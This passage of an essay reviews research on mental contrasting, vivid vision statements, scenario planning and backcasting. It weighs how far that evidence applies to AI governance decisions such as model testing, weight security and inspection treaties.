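2. She imagines the best result of fulfilling it, such as testers finding a dangerous fault while there is still time to fix it.
3. She then imagines the main obstacle in her present situation. Perhaps companies fix their release dates before the testers have access.
4. She makes a plan for that obstacle: "If a company announces a release date, then I will request access the same day."

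The first three steps make up the mental contrasting. According to Oettingen's theory, they help people connect the future they want with the obstacle to it, and that obstacle with something they can do about it. They also make people act on their expectations, so that people commit to goals they think are within reach and postpone or give up the others.

Giving up is often sensible, as when someone drops six hopeless projects to work on a promising one. But an unlikely goal in AI policy can still be worth pursuing because so much depends on it. A negotiator who puts the chance of a treaty at 10% might lose interest after mental contrasting, even if that 10% chance is worth more than anything else she could do. She would need to decide separately whether the attempt is worth making.

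*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 studies of mental contrasting used with if–then plans, with 15,907 participants in total. The studies took place outside the laboratory and concerned goals such as exercising more, eating better and finishing a course. People who used the technique did better than people who didn't by 0.336 standard deviations on average. At that effect size, a randomly chosen user would do better than a randomly chosen non-user about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the technique had no effect.

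The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies with disappointing results seemed to be missing, and a standard correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.242. Two studies of online courses, which together had 13,909 participants (87% of the total), tested an online exercise that took about eight minutes and found effects of just 0.09 and 0.06 on course completion. Wang and colleagues used a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies, so these two didn't dominate the average. Weighting every study by its number of participants instead gives an average of about 0.12.

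The online courses are also the closest match to someone reading a vision alone on the internet. Wang and colleagues left these two studies out when they looked for conditions that changed the effect, because the studies were so large that they would have dominated the results. Among the other 22, the technique worked better when an experimenter guided people in person (0.465) than when people worked from a document (0.277). This was the only clear difference, though there were too few studies to rule out differences by age, by type of goal, or between self-reports (0.403) and objective measures (0.272). In the online courses, contrasting helped people in individualist cultures but not in collectivist ones.

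The if–then plans may add little. *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* (Cross and Sheffield, 2019), a review, found an effect of 0.28 both for contrasting and for contrasting with plans. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues, 2005) found that contrasting also works when people imagine a future they fear, rather than one they hope for, and then the good things in the present that stand in its way. A reader of a scenario in which AI takes over could do the same by asking which present safeguards would have to fail first.

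So far as these results apply to AI, they favour visions that describe the transition, including its difficulties. Most visions don't, which makes them more like positive fantasies. But people in these studies chose their own wishes and found their own obstacles, and reading about somebody else's obstacles may not have the same effect. A workshop where officials work out what could block their own plans would be closer to what the psychologists tested.

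### Getting people to picture the same thing

Effort doesn't help much if people are working towards different things. Carton, Murphy and Clark (2014, *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*) think a vision can help people coordinate, but only if it contains images and the leader states only a few values. People agree more about what "laugh" looks like than about what "enjoy" looks like, and each extra value gives them another way to interpret the image. In a hospital with a long list of values, a doctor focused on efficiency may write brief instructions when a nurse who cares most about quality needs detailed ones.

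They began with all 332 short-term acute care hospitals in California and found vision statements on the websites of 151. Two coders scored the imagery in each statement and counted the values the hospital listed. The main outcome was the percentage of heart-attack patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who were not readmitted within 30 days. Full data existed for 92 of the hospitals, and the average was about 80%.

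Carton and colleagues found no clear relationship between vivid visions and readmissions until they took into account how many values each hospital stated. In hospitals with one value, each extra point of imagery was associated with a readmission rate 0.037 percentage points lower. With three values the figure was 0.021, and with five or more there was no reliable relationship. In a hospital with one value, an increase of one standard deviation in imagery (about 24 points) was associated with a rate about 0.9 percentage points lower. Carton and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about two patients per hospital per year, or 600 across California.

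That would be a large effect for rewriting a sentence, which is a reason to be suspicious. The researchers controlled for the previous year's readmissions, hospital size, reputation and many other factors, and the result held when they removed unusually influential hospitals. But their analysis had 20 explanatory variables for 92 hospitals, and adding the combination of imagery and values raised the share of differences it explained only from 60.5% to 61.9%. Imagery also correlated with good results in the previous year (0.25) at least as strongly as in the year they studied (0.21). Perhaps the visions had already been helping, or perhaps well-run hospitals also write better statements. The hospital data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they include no measure of whether staff shared a goal or coordinated well.

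To test cause and effect, Carton and colleagues recruited 186 full-time employees online to design toys for an imaginary company in 62 teams of three. One person described a toy, another improved it and chose materials within a budget, and the third finished the design. Some teams read that the company's toys "will be enjoyed by all of our customers". Others read that the toys "will make wide-eyed kids laugh and proud parents smile". Every team did the task twice, once with a single company value and once with nine. Seven children then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would like to play with each toy, and toys that nobody could build from the available materials got 0.

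The vivid vision raised the score by about 16 points when there was one value. With nine values, it lowered the score by about 3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the researchers assigned the visions at random, this is good evidence that the vivid vision improved the toys when there was one value. The evidence that it did so through a shared goal and better coordination is weaker. Teams whose members described the goal in similar words were hardly any better at staying within the budget, the measure of coordination (a correlation of 0.06), and teams that stayed within the budget made toys that were hardly any better (0.08). A statistical test of the whole sequence, from imagery to shared goal to coordination to better toys, only just supported it.

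The result may have a simpler explanation, because the vivid sentence mentioned children and children judged the toys. A designer who had read about "customers" might have given less thought to what a ten-year-old would like. Carton and colleagues did check whether people saw the vivid vision as more specific or as giving narrower instructions, and found no sign of this. They also acknowledge that "laugh" may stir stronger emotions than "enjoy". An experiment with only one pair of sentences can't separate the effects of all these differences.

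A vision can also be vivid without being concrete. "Wide-eyed kids laugh" is easy to picture, but it names no institution, stage or condition that an inspector could check. Carton and colleagues rated the specificity of the hospitals' visions separately and found no clear relationship with readmissions, and they tried to hold specificity constant in their experiment. Their work therefore supports including a memorable scene, but it doesn't show whether 40 pages on treaty inspections would help anyone coordinate.

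### When people want different things

Everyone on a toy team wanted to make a good toy. A hospital's doctors and nurses may disagree about speed and care, but they share an employer that can instruct them and decide whom to promote. AI laboratories, foundations and regulators have no common employer, and some of their goals conflict. Whether a shared picture of success would help them depends on the kind of problem they face.

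Sometimes organisations mainly need to make the same choice. If several laboratories and a regulator want a common format for reporting accidents, most of them won't care much which one they use. A clear picture of the finished system could help them settle on one, much as a shared goal is supposed to help a doctor and a nurse work together.

For a harder case, suppose two laboratories can each wait for outside tests or release a model early. If both wait, each gains 3 (the figures are invented), and if both release early, each gains 2. If only one releases early, it takes the other's customers and gains 4, while the one that waits gains 0. Each laboratory gains more by releasing early whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Even if both directors vividly imagined the same world in which every model is tested, both would still have a reason to release early.

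Now suppose that customers distrust untested models, so a laboratory that releases early on its own gains only 2. Each laboratory then does best by waiting if it expects the other to wait. A vision could make a real difference here if both directors accept it and each knows that the other does. In the harsher case, a vision would have to change the gains, for example by leading legislators to fine companies that skip the tests.

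Another difficulty is that when organisations with different aims write a vision together, each is likely to want its own value included. If the laboratory adds innovation, the regulator adds safety, the foundation adds fairness and others add more, the list may exceed four values, the point beyond which imagery stopped mattering in the hospitals Carton and colleagues studied. They suggest that a long list might do less harm if the people writing it say clearly which values come first. But a laboratory and a regulator may disagree about whether innovation or safety should come first.

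Contrasting runs into a similar problem, because one organisation's obstacle can be another's goal. A regulator may see a company's refusal to share a model's weights as the main obstacle to proper testing, while the company sees it as protection against theft. But Wang and colleagues cite a bargaining experiment by Kirk, Oettingen and Gollwitzer in which contrasting combined with if–then plans worked better than either alone, so the technique may be of some use to negotiators. The regulator and the company could each list their obstacles before they meet, then look for an arrangement that removes both, such as letting the testers work on the company's own secure computers.

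## How working through a scenario changes expert judgement

A vision could also affect decisions by changing which options experts think are worth backing, even if it doesn't make anyone work harder or cooperate better. The closest evidence comes from scenario planning, in which people work through several possible futures and judge their options in each. Companies and governments have done this for decades, but researchers have rarely tested whether it changes anyone's judgement.

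### How scenario planning works

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method of scenario planning. Suppose a port's managers want to decide what to build. They list the forces that could affect the port, such as fuel prices and trade policy, and draw diagrams of how these influence one another. Each diagram leads to an outcome, such as the number of containers arriving each year, and the managers name the highest and lowest values they find plausible. They then pick the two outcomes that are most uncertain and matter most. If these are the volume of world trade and the share of goods made at home, the high and low values of each combine into a grid of four futures. Finally, the managers write a story about how the world reached each future.

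Participants then use the stories to compare options. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) describes workshops that end with participants plotting the risk and return of each major decision in every future. A rail link that pays off in all four futures would look safer than a large new terminal that pays off in only one.

Asking people for "plausible" outcomes may discourage them from imagining extreme ones. Derbyshire and colleagues asked people for extreme outcomes of further coronavirus waves or of changes in the British housing market. People asked for "plausible" extremes gave much the same values as people asked for "probable" ones, while people asked for "surprising" extremes gave more extreme values. Experts who write plausible futures for AI may therefore stay too close to what they already expect, in a field where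 Patel's expectations shifted by years within a single year.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces scenario planning to American and French government agencies, which began using it in the 1950s for policies with effects lasting decades. The oil company Shell took it up in the late 1960s. Shell's successful response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 brought the method to other companies' attention, and by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using it.

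Much of scenario planning's reputation still rests on stories like Shell's. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) retells two more. In 2001, the delivery company UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops after its managers became convinced, through a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market, that they needed retail locations. A credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron survived Enron's collapse because its managers had considered futures without Enron and reduced their dependence on it.

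These stories are weak evidence, because managers have little reason to publicise a scenario exercise that led to a bad purchase or to nothing. Paul Schoemaker, one of the most cited writers on the method, has called the evidence for it "anecdotal". Pierre Wack, whose writings made Shell's approach well known, thought scenarios should change how decision-makers see the world, but warned that "more often than not it does not happen".

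### Freight experts and the year 2037

Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement, and all three used students. They ran three field studies of their own with people who plan, run or use America's freight network, including company executives and government planners. They built four scenarios for the studies, each with a 12-page brochure and a five-minute newscast dated 2 November 2037.

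The workshops took place at Washington State's transport department, an ocean port and the federal transport department. Each host chose real investments for the experts to assess, such as highways and rail lines, and told them their answers would inform its plans.

In the first two workshops, the experts answered the same questions three times:

1. Before seeing any scenario, they said whether the host should make each investment, given the next 30 years, and how sure they were.
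2. They then worked through one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random while keeping a similar mix of experts in each group. After discussing what it meant for the region, they each divided 100 points among the investments by how useful these would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They then answered the original questions again.
3. After lunch, they watched the newscasts for all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes and discussed which investments did well in most futures. They answered the questions a final time then or within a week.

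At the port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements (71.3%) after working through one scenario. Even a small shift in confidence counted as a change, so an expert who went from 75% to 85% sure of a "yes" counted as more favourable. An investment counted as useful in a scenario if it received at least an equal share of the points and that share was at least three times its share of vetoes. An investment counted as wasteful under the reverse rule.

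| Investment in the expert's scenario | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 39 (62.9%) | 23 (37.1%) |
| Wasteful | 70 | 22 (31.4%) | 48 (68.6%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48.1%) | 81 (51.9%) |
| All | 288 | 136 (47.2%) | 152 (52.8%) |

So the experts tended to become more favourable to whatever suited the scenario they had just spent a morning working through. But of the 62 changed judgements about useful investments, 39 moved in that direction and 23 moved the other way. Phadnis and colleagues report that chance would produce a result like this less than once in a thousand times. A simple binomial calculation from the same figures gives about one in a hundred. Even that overstates the evidence, because it treats every judgement as independent, although a single expert could make as many as 15 of them.

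The studies had no control group, since the hosts wanted everyone's advice. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so some of the 71.3% would probably have changed anyway. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random wavering wouldn't favour useful investments over wasteful ones, but it doesn't prove that the scenario caused them. The experts themselves voted on which investments were useful, so a persuasive colleague could have influenced both the votes and the later answers.

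Experts who were certain beforehand seemed less open to changing their judgements. At the port, they changed 19 of 52 (36.5%), compared with about 76% for the other experts. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that experts who are certain may dismiss a scenario that conflicts with their expectations, but they also note a simpler explanation. Someone already certain of a "yes" can't become more favourable, so their judgement can move in only one direction. If that halved the 76% rate, certain experts would change about 38% of their judgements, so the limit of the scale could explain nearly the whole difference.

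Using several scenarios did not lower the experts' overall confidence. At the port, their average confidence was 0.81 both before and after the workshop, although 69.5% of individual judgements had changed. In Washington, experts gave 158 judgements the highest level of confidence beforehand and 157 afterwards, even though 51 judgements fell from that level and 50 rose to it. Five experts who had been most confident about investing in cargo airports in the west of the state became less sure or turned against it, while six became highly confident about investing in the Columbia and Snake river waterways.

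The third workshop tested something closer to a policy choice. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings, 27 experts chose among four ways to allocate money. The least flexible was to fund specific projects immediately, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure without naming projects. After the experts had worked with several scenarios, the least flexible option's share of choices fell from 65% to 50%. The second most flexible option gained the most, rising from 12% to 23%.

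Some experts may have given the answer that seemed expected, because the questionnaire highlighted how flexible each option was and they had just spent an afternoon considering how different the future might be. But *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), a controlled study, found a similar effect. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with the help of a tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that worked well across the whole range of uncertainties.

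Flexibility can also delay necessary work. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many experts stayed with specific projects because America's roads and bridges were in poor condition and needed work whatever happened. A government that sets money aside for AI safety without naming projects could similarly have hired nobody by the time a dangerous model appears.

### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

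The earlier student experiments had different results on confidence. In *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities that mattered to them, such as a company's profit margin, after using scenarios. Schoemaker thinks scenarios may work by using one bias to counter another. People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, even though the story can't come true unless every part does. This error, the conjunction fallacy, could lead managers to take a vivid story about a price war too seriously, and so offset their excessive certainty that prices will stay the same.

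Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found by contrast that reading scenarios made students more confident in their forecasts. They had 186 students read zero, one or two scenarios and then forecast things like Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

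These results may conflict less than they seem to, because confidence and uncertainty aren't quite the same. A student might widen the range of murder rates she considers possible and also feel surer that her range is a good answer. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect the students' uncertainty. The freight experts rated their confidence in a yes-or-no recommendation, which is a third measure. Kuhn and Sniezek also had a control group, unlike Schoemaker, whose students knew more about what they were forecasting.

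*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) counts the freight studies as a failure to replicate Schoemaker's result, and so as some evidence against his explanation. Schoemaker objects that such comparisons need to account for how the studies differed. At the least, a workshop organiser shouldn't assume that showing people several futures will correct overconfidence.

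### When scenarios make decisions worse

None of these studies could check whether the experts' judgements got better, because nobody knows yet which rail lines America will need in the 2040s. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, avoided this problem by inventing products whose true expected demand they knew. They gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets. The students had to forecast the next week's demand and decide how many to make. Some saw only the sales figures, while others also read a best case and a worst case for each product. In the worst case for one phone, for example, the company was in a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

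Expected demand was always 125 units. Students without scenarios missed this by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those who read mildly worded scenarios and 23.4 for those who read strongly worded ones. Ordinary forecasting software missed it by 10.7. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions: expected sales under their plans averaged 628 units (mild) or 643 (strong), compared with 665 for students without scenarios and about 696 for the best possible plan.

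Students given a best-case and a worst-case scenario seem to have believed whichever one matched the latest week of sales and ignored the other. For products with fairly steady sales, each extra unit of demand in the last week was only random variation, but it raised forecasts by about 1.06 units without scenarios and about 1.52 with them. An official who reads a hopeful and a frightening scenario about AI might make a similar mistake, believing the frightening one and dismissing the hopeful one in a week with a serious accident, then doing the reverse after a month of medical breakthroughs.

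The experiment gave scenarios unusually little chance to help, because demand varied at random around a fixed average and no story about suppliers could contain real information about it. In real life, a dispute with a supplier does affect sales, and a manager would be wrong to ignore it. The students also worked from short paragraphs and had no colleagues to challenge them. But other experiments also suggest that opposing scenarios don't simply balance each other. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, seeing a second, opposing scenario led people to make more extreme forecasts from the first and to feel more confident in them.

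Despite the harm, the students who were given scenarios thought the scenarios had helped. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at 4.4 (mild) and 4.3 (strong). We should therefore be cautious about studies that rely on what participants think of their own decisions. Phadnis and colleagues describe one by Meissner and Wulf (2013), in which students who used scenarios reported making better decisions, but Goodwin's students might have said the same. The students in Meissner and Wulf's study also showed less framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words. This would be useful for officials if it also holds for them, since they hear the same AI policy described as protecting citizens and as holding back industry.

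The study by Bodin and colleagues has the same weakness. After scenario workshops, 170 people from ten organisations described their decision-making as much more intuitive (up from 2.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale) and much less rational (down from 3.8 to 2.7). The questionnaire defines "rational" as choosing carefully and logically and checking the facts. Bodin and colleagues see the shift as a move towards more creative thinking, which may help someone looking for new policies but would be less welcome in someone deciding whether a model's test results are good enough for release. A comparison group of 44 people hardly changed on either measure, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the groups at random, and this group had rated itself much less rational at the start (3.0).

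### Changing course, and making money

Scenarios might be most useful when a strategy that used to work has stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), people played a business game in which they could succeed only by changing strategy partway through. Players who first imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. Imagining these futures helped less when a player had been very successful with the old strategy.

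This is stronger evidence that scenarios help than the freight studies provide, because the game had a right answer and switching strategies led to it. But because switching was right, the game can't show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon strategies they should keep. If the result carries over to AI, scenarios would help least at the laboratories that have benefited most from releasing models quickly, and their decisions probably matter most.

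Organisations can also resist by defending a failing strategy, putting off the decision or leaving it to somebody else. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and suggests that interviewing participants beforehand can reveal whether an organisation is ready to listen. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025) warns that many organisations fail to carry a workshop's lessons into their decisions, even when the workshop goes well. The freight studies couldn't test this, because the experts weren't accountable for their recommendations and the researchers didn't measure how long the changes in their judgement lasted.

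A different approach is to test whether companies that use scenarios do better. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that scenario planning was associated with faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profits. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, stronger firms may be more likely to plan with scenarios, just as strong organisations may be more likely to write visions. Measuring planning first and profits several years later would help, because later profits can't cause earlier planning, but good management could still explain both.

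### One good future or several

The freight scenarios described futures that might happen, and nobody asked the experts to want them. But if working through one possible future makes people favour whatever would suit that future, working through a positive vision should do the same. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used a positive vision.

The effect of a vision could be larger, because people may prefer to believe in good futures. Goodwin and colleagues cite work by Newby-Clark and others in which people predicting how long a task would take focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. The effect could also be smaller, because readers may suspect that a vision from an AI company is a sales pitch and discount it, and because someone who skims an essay online engages with it much less than an expert who spends a morning discussing a scenario with a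 dozen colleagues.

Suppose an official can fund one of three policies: training inspectors to count chips under a treaty, protecting laboratories against the theft of model weights, or setting up a testing team that can switch to whichever danger becomes most urgent. She has read a vision in which America and China have made an enforceable deal and AI is advancing slowly. She scores each policy's usefulness in that future on an invented scale from 0 to 10. She then adds three more futures by changing whether there is a deal and how fast AI advances.

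| Future | Treaty inspectors | Laboratory security | Testing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, slow progress (the vision) | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Deal, fast progress | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| No deal, slow progress | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| No deal, fast progress | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

If she considers only the vision, the inspectors score far higher than the other options. Across all four futures, they come last, because without a deal they have almost nothing to inspect. Laboratory security has the best average, and the testing team has the best worst case, never scoring below 5. Someone who had read only the vision would never rank the testing team first, because there is little reason to pay for flexibility when considering only one future.

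The averages treat all four futures as equally likely, which she may not believe. If p is the probability of the good future and the other three share the rest equally, the expected scores are:

inspectors = 9p + 2.33(1 − p)

security = 4p + 7.33(1 − p)

testing team = 6

Security is best if p is below 40%, the testing team if p is between 40% and 55%, and the inspectors if p is above 55%. The vision could mislead her even if every statement in it is true. If its vivid detail makes the good future feel 60% likely when the evidence supports only 25%, she will fund the inspectors when her own scores favour security. Writing down p before and after reading the vision would let her notice any change and ask what evidence justifies it.

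But this method also has a weakness, because it treats the futures as outside her control. That was reasonable for Shell, which couldn't set the price of oil, and it is for a port, which can't decide how much the world trades. But governments can decide whether to make a deal, and having trained inspectors might make them more willing to sign one. Suppose she thinks a deal would be worth 100 points on the same scale, not counting how useful any policy would be once the deal exists. If having inspectors ready raised the chance of a deal by five percentage points, that would add 5 points to their average of 4, putting them ahead of both alternatives at about 9.

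A vision that explains the transition well could help her notice this benefit, which she would miss if she only asked how each policy performs in each future. The scenarios can't show whether the five points are realistic. She would do better to ask the negotiators whether a lack of inspectors is really what is holding up the deal.

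## Planning backwards from a desired future

Backcasting is a planning method that starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. For example, an official might start from a signed treaty, ask what must have happened just before it, and identify the need for inspectors and then for people to train them. Planners have used backcasting since the 1970s, mostly for energy and the environment, and a researcher at Delft University of Technology later studied what had become of three Dutch projects that used it.

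### Where the method came from

*Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) traces the method to a dispute about energy. Forecasters in the 1970s extended past trends, so they predicted rapidly rising demand and recommended large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. Critics such as Amory Lovins instead imagined a future society that used little energy and got it from renewable sources, then asked which policies would lead there. In 1982 John Robinson turned this approach into six steps. The central one was to model the whole economy in the final year and work out how much energy it would need. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different energy futures were and how each would affect society and the environment, not to produce a blueprint.

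Swedish researchers then applied backcasting to transport and other long-term environmental problems. One of them, Karl Dreborg, argued in 1996 that people's sense of what is possible can itself prevent change, and that forecasts based on present trends are unlikely to lead to solutions that break with those trends. He thought backcasting was most useful under five conditions:

- The problem is complex and persistent.
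- Solving it requires a major change.
- Dominant trends are part of the problem.
- Markets don't solve it, because some of the harm falls on people outside the transaction.
- There is enough time to develop alternatives that take a long time to develop.

AI governance seems to meet the first four conditions. Competition between laboratories is a dominant trend and part of the problem, and people harmed by the misuse of a model may never have been its developer's customers. Whether AI governance meets the fifth condition depends on how soon AI does most expert work.

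Early backcasts were mostly the work of analysts, but a Dutch government programme for sustainable technology that began in 1993 also involved companies, researchers, officials and public interest groups. The programme set its main target by working backwards. It assumed that the population would double, that each person would become five times as rich, and that total environmental damage had to halve. Each unit of consumption would then have to do 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 times less damage. Other plausible assumptions gave figures between about 10 and 30, and the programme settled on 20. Someone extending the existing trend in efficiency would have had no reason to choose so large a number.

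### The five steps

Quist compared four versions of backcasting and combined them into five steps. The Dutch project on meat alternatives shows what each involves.

1. Participants agree on the problem and on what a solution must achieve. Meat production did a great deal of environmental damage, so a replacement had to do about 20 times less and still appeal to people who like meat.
2. They describe the desired future. In this one, new protein foods would replace 40% of the meat eaten in the Netherlands by 2035, and 5% by 2005.
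3. They look back from that future and ask what had to change.
4. They work out the details and write an agenda. The researchers narrowed a huge range of possible foods down to seven, and proposed actions from consumer research to rules for shrinking the meat industry.
5. They find people to carry out the agenda and pay for it.

In practice participants go back and forth between steps, for example by revising the vision after a cost estimate.

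The third step gives the method its name, but Quist calls it "the least developed" part. Organisers had few tools for it and often relied on intuition. In one project, the step consisted of asking which technological, cultural and organisational changes the vision would require. *Backcasting for sustainable futures and system innovations* (2007), a set of Quist's lecture slides, lists these changes for meat: consumers would have to accept the new foods, the livestock industry would have to shrink while a new industry grew, and food scientists would need new knowledge.

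These answers are sensible, but someone could have reached them without thinking backwards. They leave out which change has to come first and how long each would take. A food company can't plan a factory around "consumers accept the new foods" unless it knows whether that happens before or after the factory opens.

### Does the direction matter?

*Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) compared people who planned the steps to a goal in reverse order with people who planned them in chronological order. Those who planned backwards were more motivated, more confident of success and less pressed for time, and they performed better on tasks related to the goal. They seemed to benefit from seeing more clearly what they had to do, especially when the goal was complicated to plan.

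*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports four experiments on how long people expect a task to take. People who planned backwards predicted that they would finish later than people who planned forwards or who received no instructions about direction. In the fourth experiment, the backward planners' predictions were also less over-optimistic. Planning backwards seemed to draw people's attention to steps they might have missed and to obstacles such as interruptions.

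These findings are compatible, since someone can become surer of reaching a goal while expecting it to take longer. A more realistic date would help a government decide when to start training inspectors. But the participants in these experiments were planning personal tasks and had a fair idea of what finishing would involve. Nobody has inspected every major AI developer before, and many of the steps would depend on organisations that may refuse to take them. The experiments are a reason to try working backwards in AI policy, but only weak evidence that it would help.

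### Three Dutch projects, up to ten years later

Quist studied three projects on food and farming, using documents and about 30 interviews. Quist had worked on two of the three, and many interviewees had organised or taken part in the projects, so they had some reason to see the results favourably.

| | Meat alternatives | Household nutrition | Multiple land use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993–1996 | 1998–2000 | 1993–1997 |
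| Vision | New protein foods replace 40% of Dutch meat | Three ways for households to eat sustainably in 2050 | The same land serves farming, nature, recreation and water supply |
| People involved | 100–150 | 40–50 | 100–150 |
| Cost and funders | About €2 million, from ministries and companies | About €200,000, including about €100,000 from the EU | About €2 million, from ministries and regional organisations |
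| Main follow-up | A research programme and product development | Three funding proposals, all unsuccessful | A regional programme worth €5–10 million |

The meat project needed the support of the Ministry of Agriculture, but some members of the national agricultural research council wanted to make livestock farming more profitable instead of looking for a substitute. They accepted the topic only after long discussions and a change of name, from "alternative protein sources" to the more neutral "Novel Protein Foods". The researchers compared seven foods made from sources such as peas, lupins and mould, and estimated that these would do 10 to 30 times less environmental damage than pork.

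Its clearest follow-up was Profetas, a research programme that ran from 1999 to 2004 with 15 doctoral and postdoctoral projects. The meat project's former manager chaired its committee. Research councils paid most of the roughly €1.5 million cost, and the Ministry of Agriculture, a food research centre and five companies paid the rest. The company DSM also developed a food ingredient from mould, but postponed its launch in 2004 when a price war between supermarkets made meat very cheap.

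Other follow-up is harder to trace to the project. In 2005 the dairy company Campina, which had taken part in the project's discussions, launched a meat alternative called Valess. Quist counts it as a spin-off. But Campina bought the patent from an independent inventor, and might well have done so without the project. Valess also contains milk protein, whereas the vision called for foods from non-animal sources.

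The target of replacing 40% of meat by 2035, or by 2040 as the lecture slides have it, now looks very unlikely to be met. Quist found that sales of meat alternatives were growing by 10–15% a year, but their market share was still below the 5% set for 2005. If the share had been 5% in 2005 and had kept growing at those rates, it would have reached 40% between about 2020 and 2027. It did not, and Wageningen University's yearly estimates suggest that Dutch people ate roughly as much meat per head in the early 2020s as in 2005.

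The land-use project grew out of workshops on the future of food. Its organisers chose Winterswijk, a farming region in the eastern Netherlands, partly because people there were already enthusiastic. They asked local organisations what they wanted from the land and combined the answers on maps, which showed that much of the area could serve five to ten purposes at once. A steering group of 20 local organisations and other interested parties then took over the project, and the province of Gelderland contributed about €5 million in money and staff time to the follow-up.

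Some of this follow-up was practical. Fourteen farmers tried older ways of using their fields that support more plants and animals, and eight farmers and landowners grew fruit, nuts and mushrooms alongside timber and grazing. Schemes that needed new technology did worse. One farmer was willing to build a pig house that would cut emissions by 90% and reuse the animals' heat, but gave up after an outbreak of swine fever. The company Nutreco built a cheaper and less ambitious version elsewhere. The programme also neglected the economics. It hadn't worked out how to market the nuts, and European rules made it hard to pay farmers for looking after the landscape.

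In the household project, people from companies, government, research and public interest groups took part mainly through two one-day workshops. Their three visions were a high-tech kitchen that orders its own food, a neighbourhood food centre that replaces most private cooking, and a household that grows much of what it eats. When the organisers checked the visions, they found that the neighbourhood centre would have used more energy than people's own kitchens, judging by the energy use of existing restaurants. Participants applied for money to develop some of the ideas but were turned down each time, and the visions faded away. Other companies bought the two firms that might have carried the work forward and gave up on sustainability.

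Even the two more successful projects had produced only what Quist calls niches, small areas of activity that might grow but hadn't changed how the country produced its food. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011) subtitled their article on the impact of such projects "from vision to niche". In 2006 an official at the environment ministry complained that "these results after eight years are too little and too limited" for projects that had cost about €2 million each. Quist replied that a major purpose had been to create knowledge, and that the government had then done too little to help new products reach the market.

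### Why two of the projects had more follow-up

Quist looked for features that the meat and land-use projects shared and the household project lacked:

- They each developed a single vision in detail.
- Each had two champions, who promoted the vision at different stages or in different circles.
- Senior people in ministries and companies protected the project.
- Some participants contributed money or staff, as well as their time in meetings.
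- Small groups of key participants had a strong influence on the content.
- The organisers aimed for follow-up, and groups of participants came to agree on the problem and how to solve it.

Quist thinks the household project was held back by pursuing several visions at once and by its organisers' concentration on academic results. Luck also mattered. The board of the national research organisation happened to want a programme combining several disciplines just as the meat project was producing its first results, while takeovers and swine fever removed participants who might have invested.

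This isn't a reliable recipe, because when two projects succeed and one fails, any difference between the failed project and the others can look like a cause. The household project also had a tenth of the money, which might explain most of the result. Quist treats a sufficient budget as a precondition and acknowledges that we can't tell from these cases which factors matter most. Some factors may also be signs of existing support. A company that pays towards a project probably likes the idea already, and might have funded similar work without a backcast.

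More surprisingly, the household project had the least follow-up, even though all its participants strongly influenced its visions. In the other two projects, most participants worked with choices that a few people had already made. Anyone planning an AI workshop should therefore not assume that people will act on a vision because they helped to write it. Whether they can commit their organisation's money may matter more.

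Quist also had no comparison with similar projects that didn't use backcasting, and didn't measure whether the money led to better outcomes than it would have elsewhere. So the study provides fairly good evidence that a vision can lead to years of funded work, but little evidence about whether that work was the best use of the funds.

### Working backwards from inspected AI developers

An AI backcast could start from the condition that, by the time AI does most expert work, outside inspectors have examined every frontier developer within the past year. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. The inspectors must be able to see models that the company uses only internally, since these may be more capable than the ones it sells. All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the method works.

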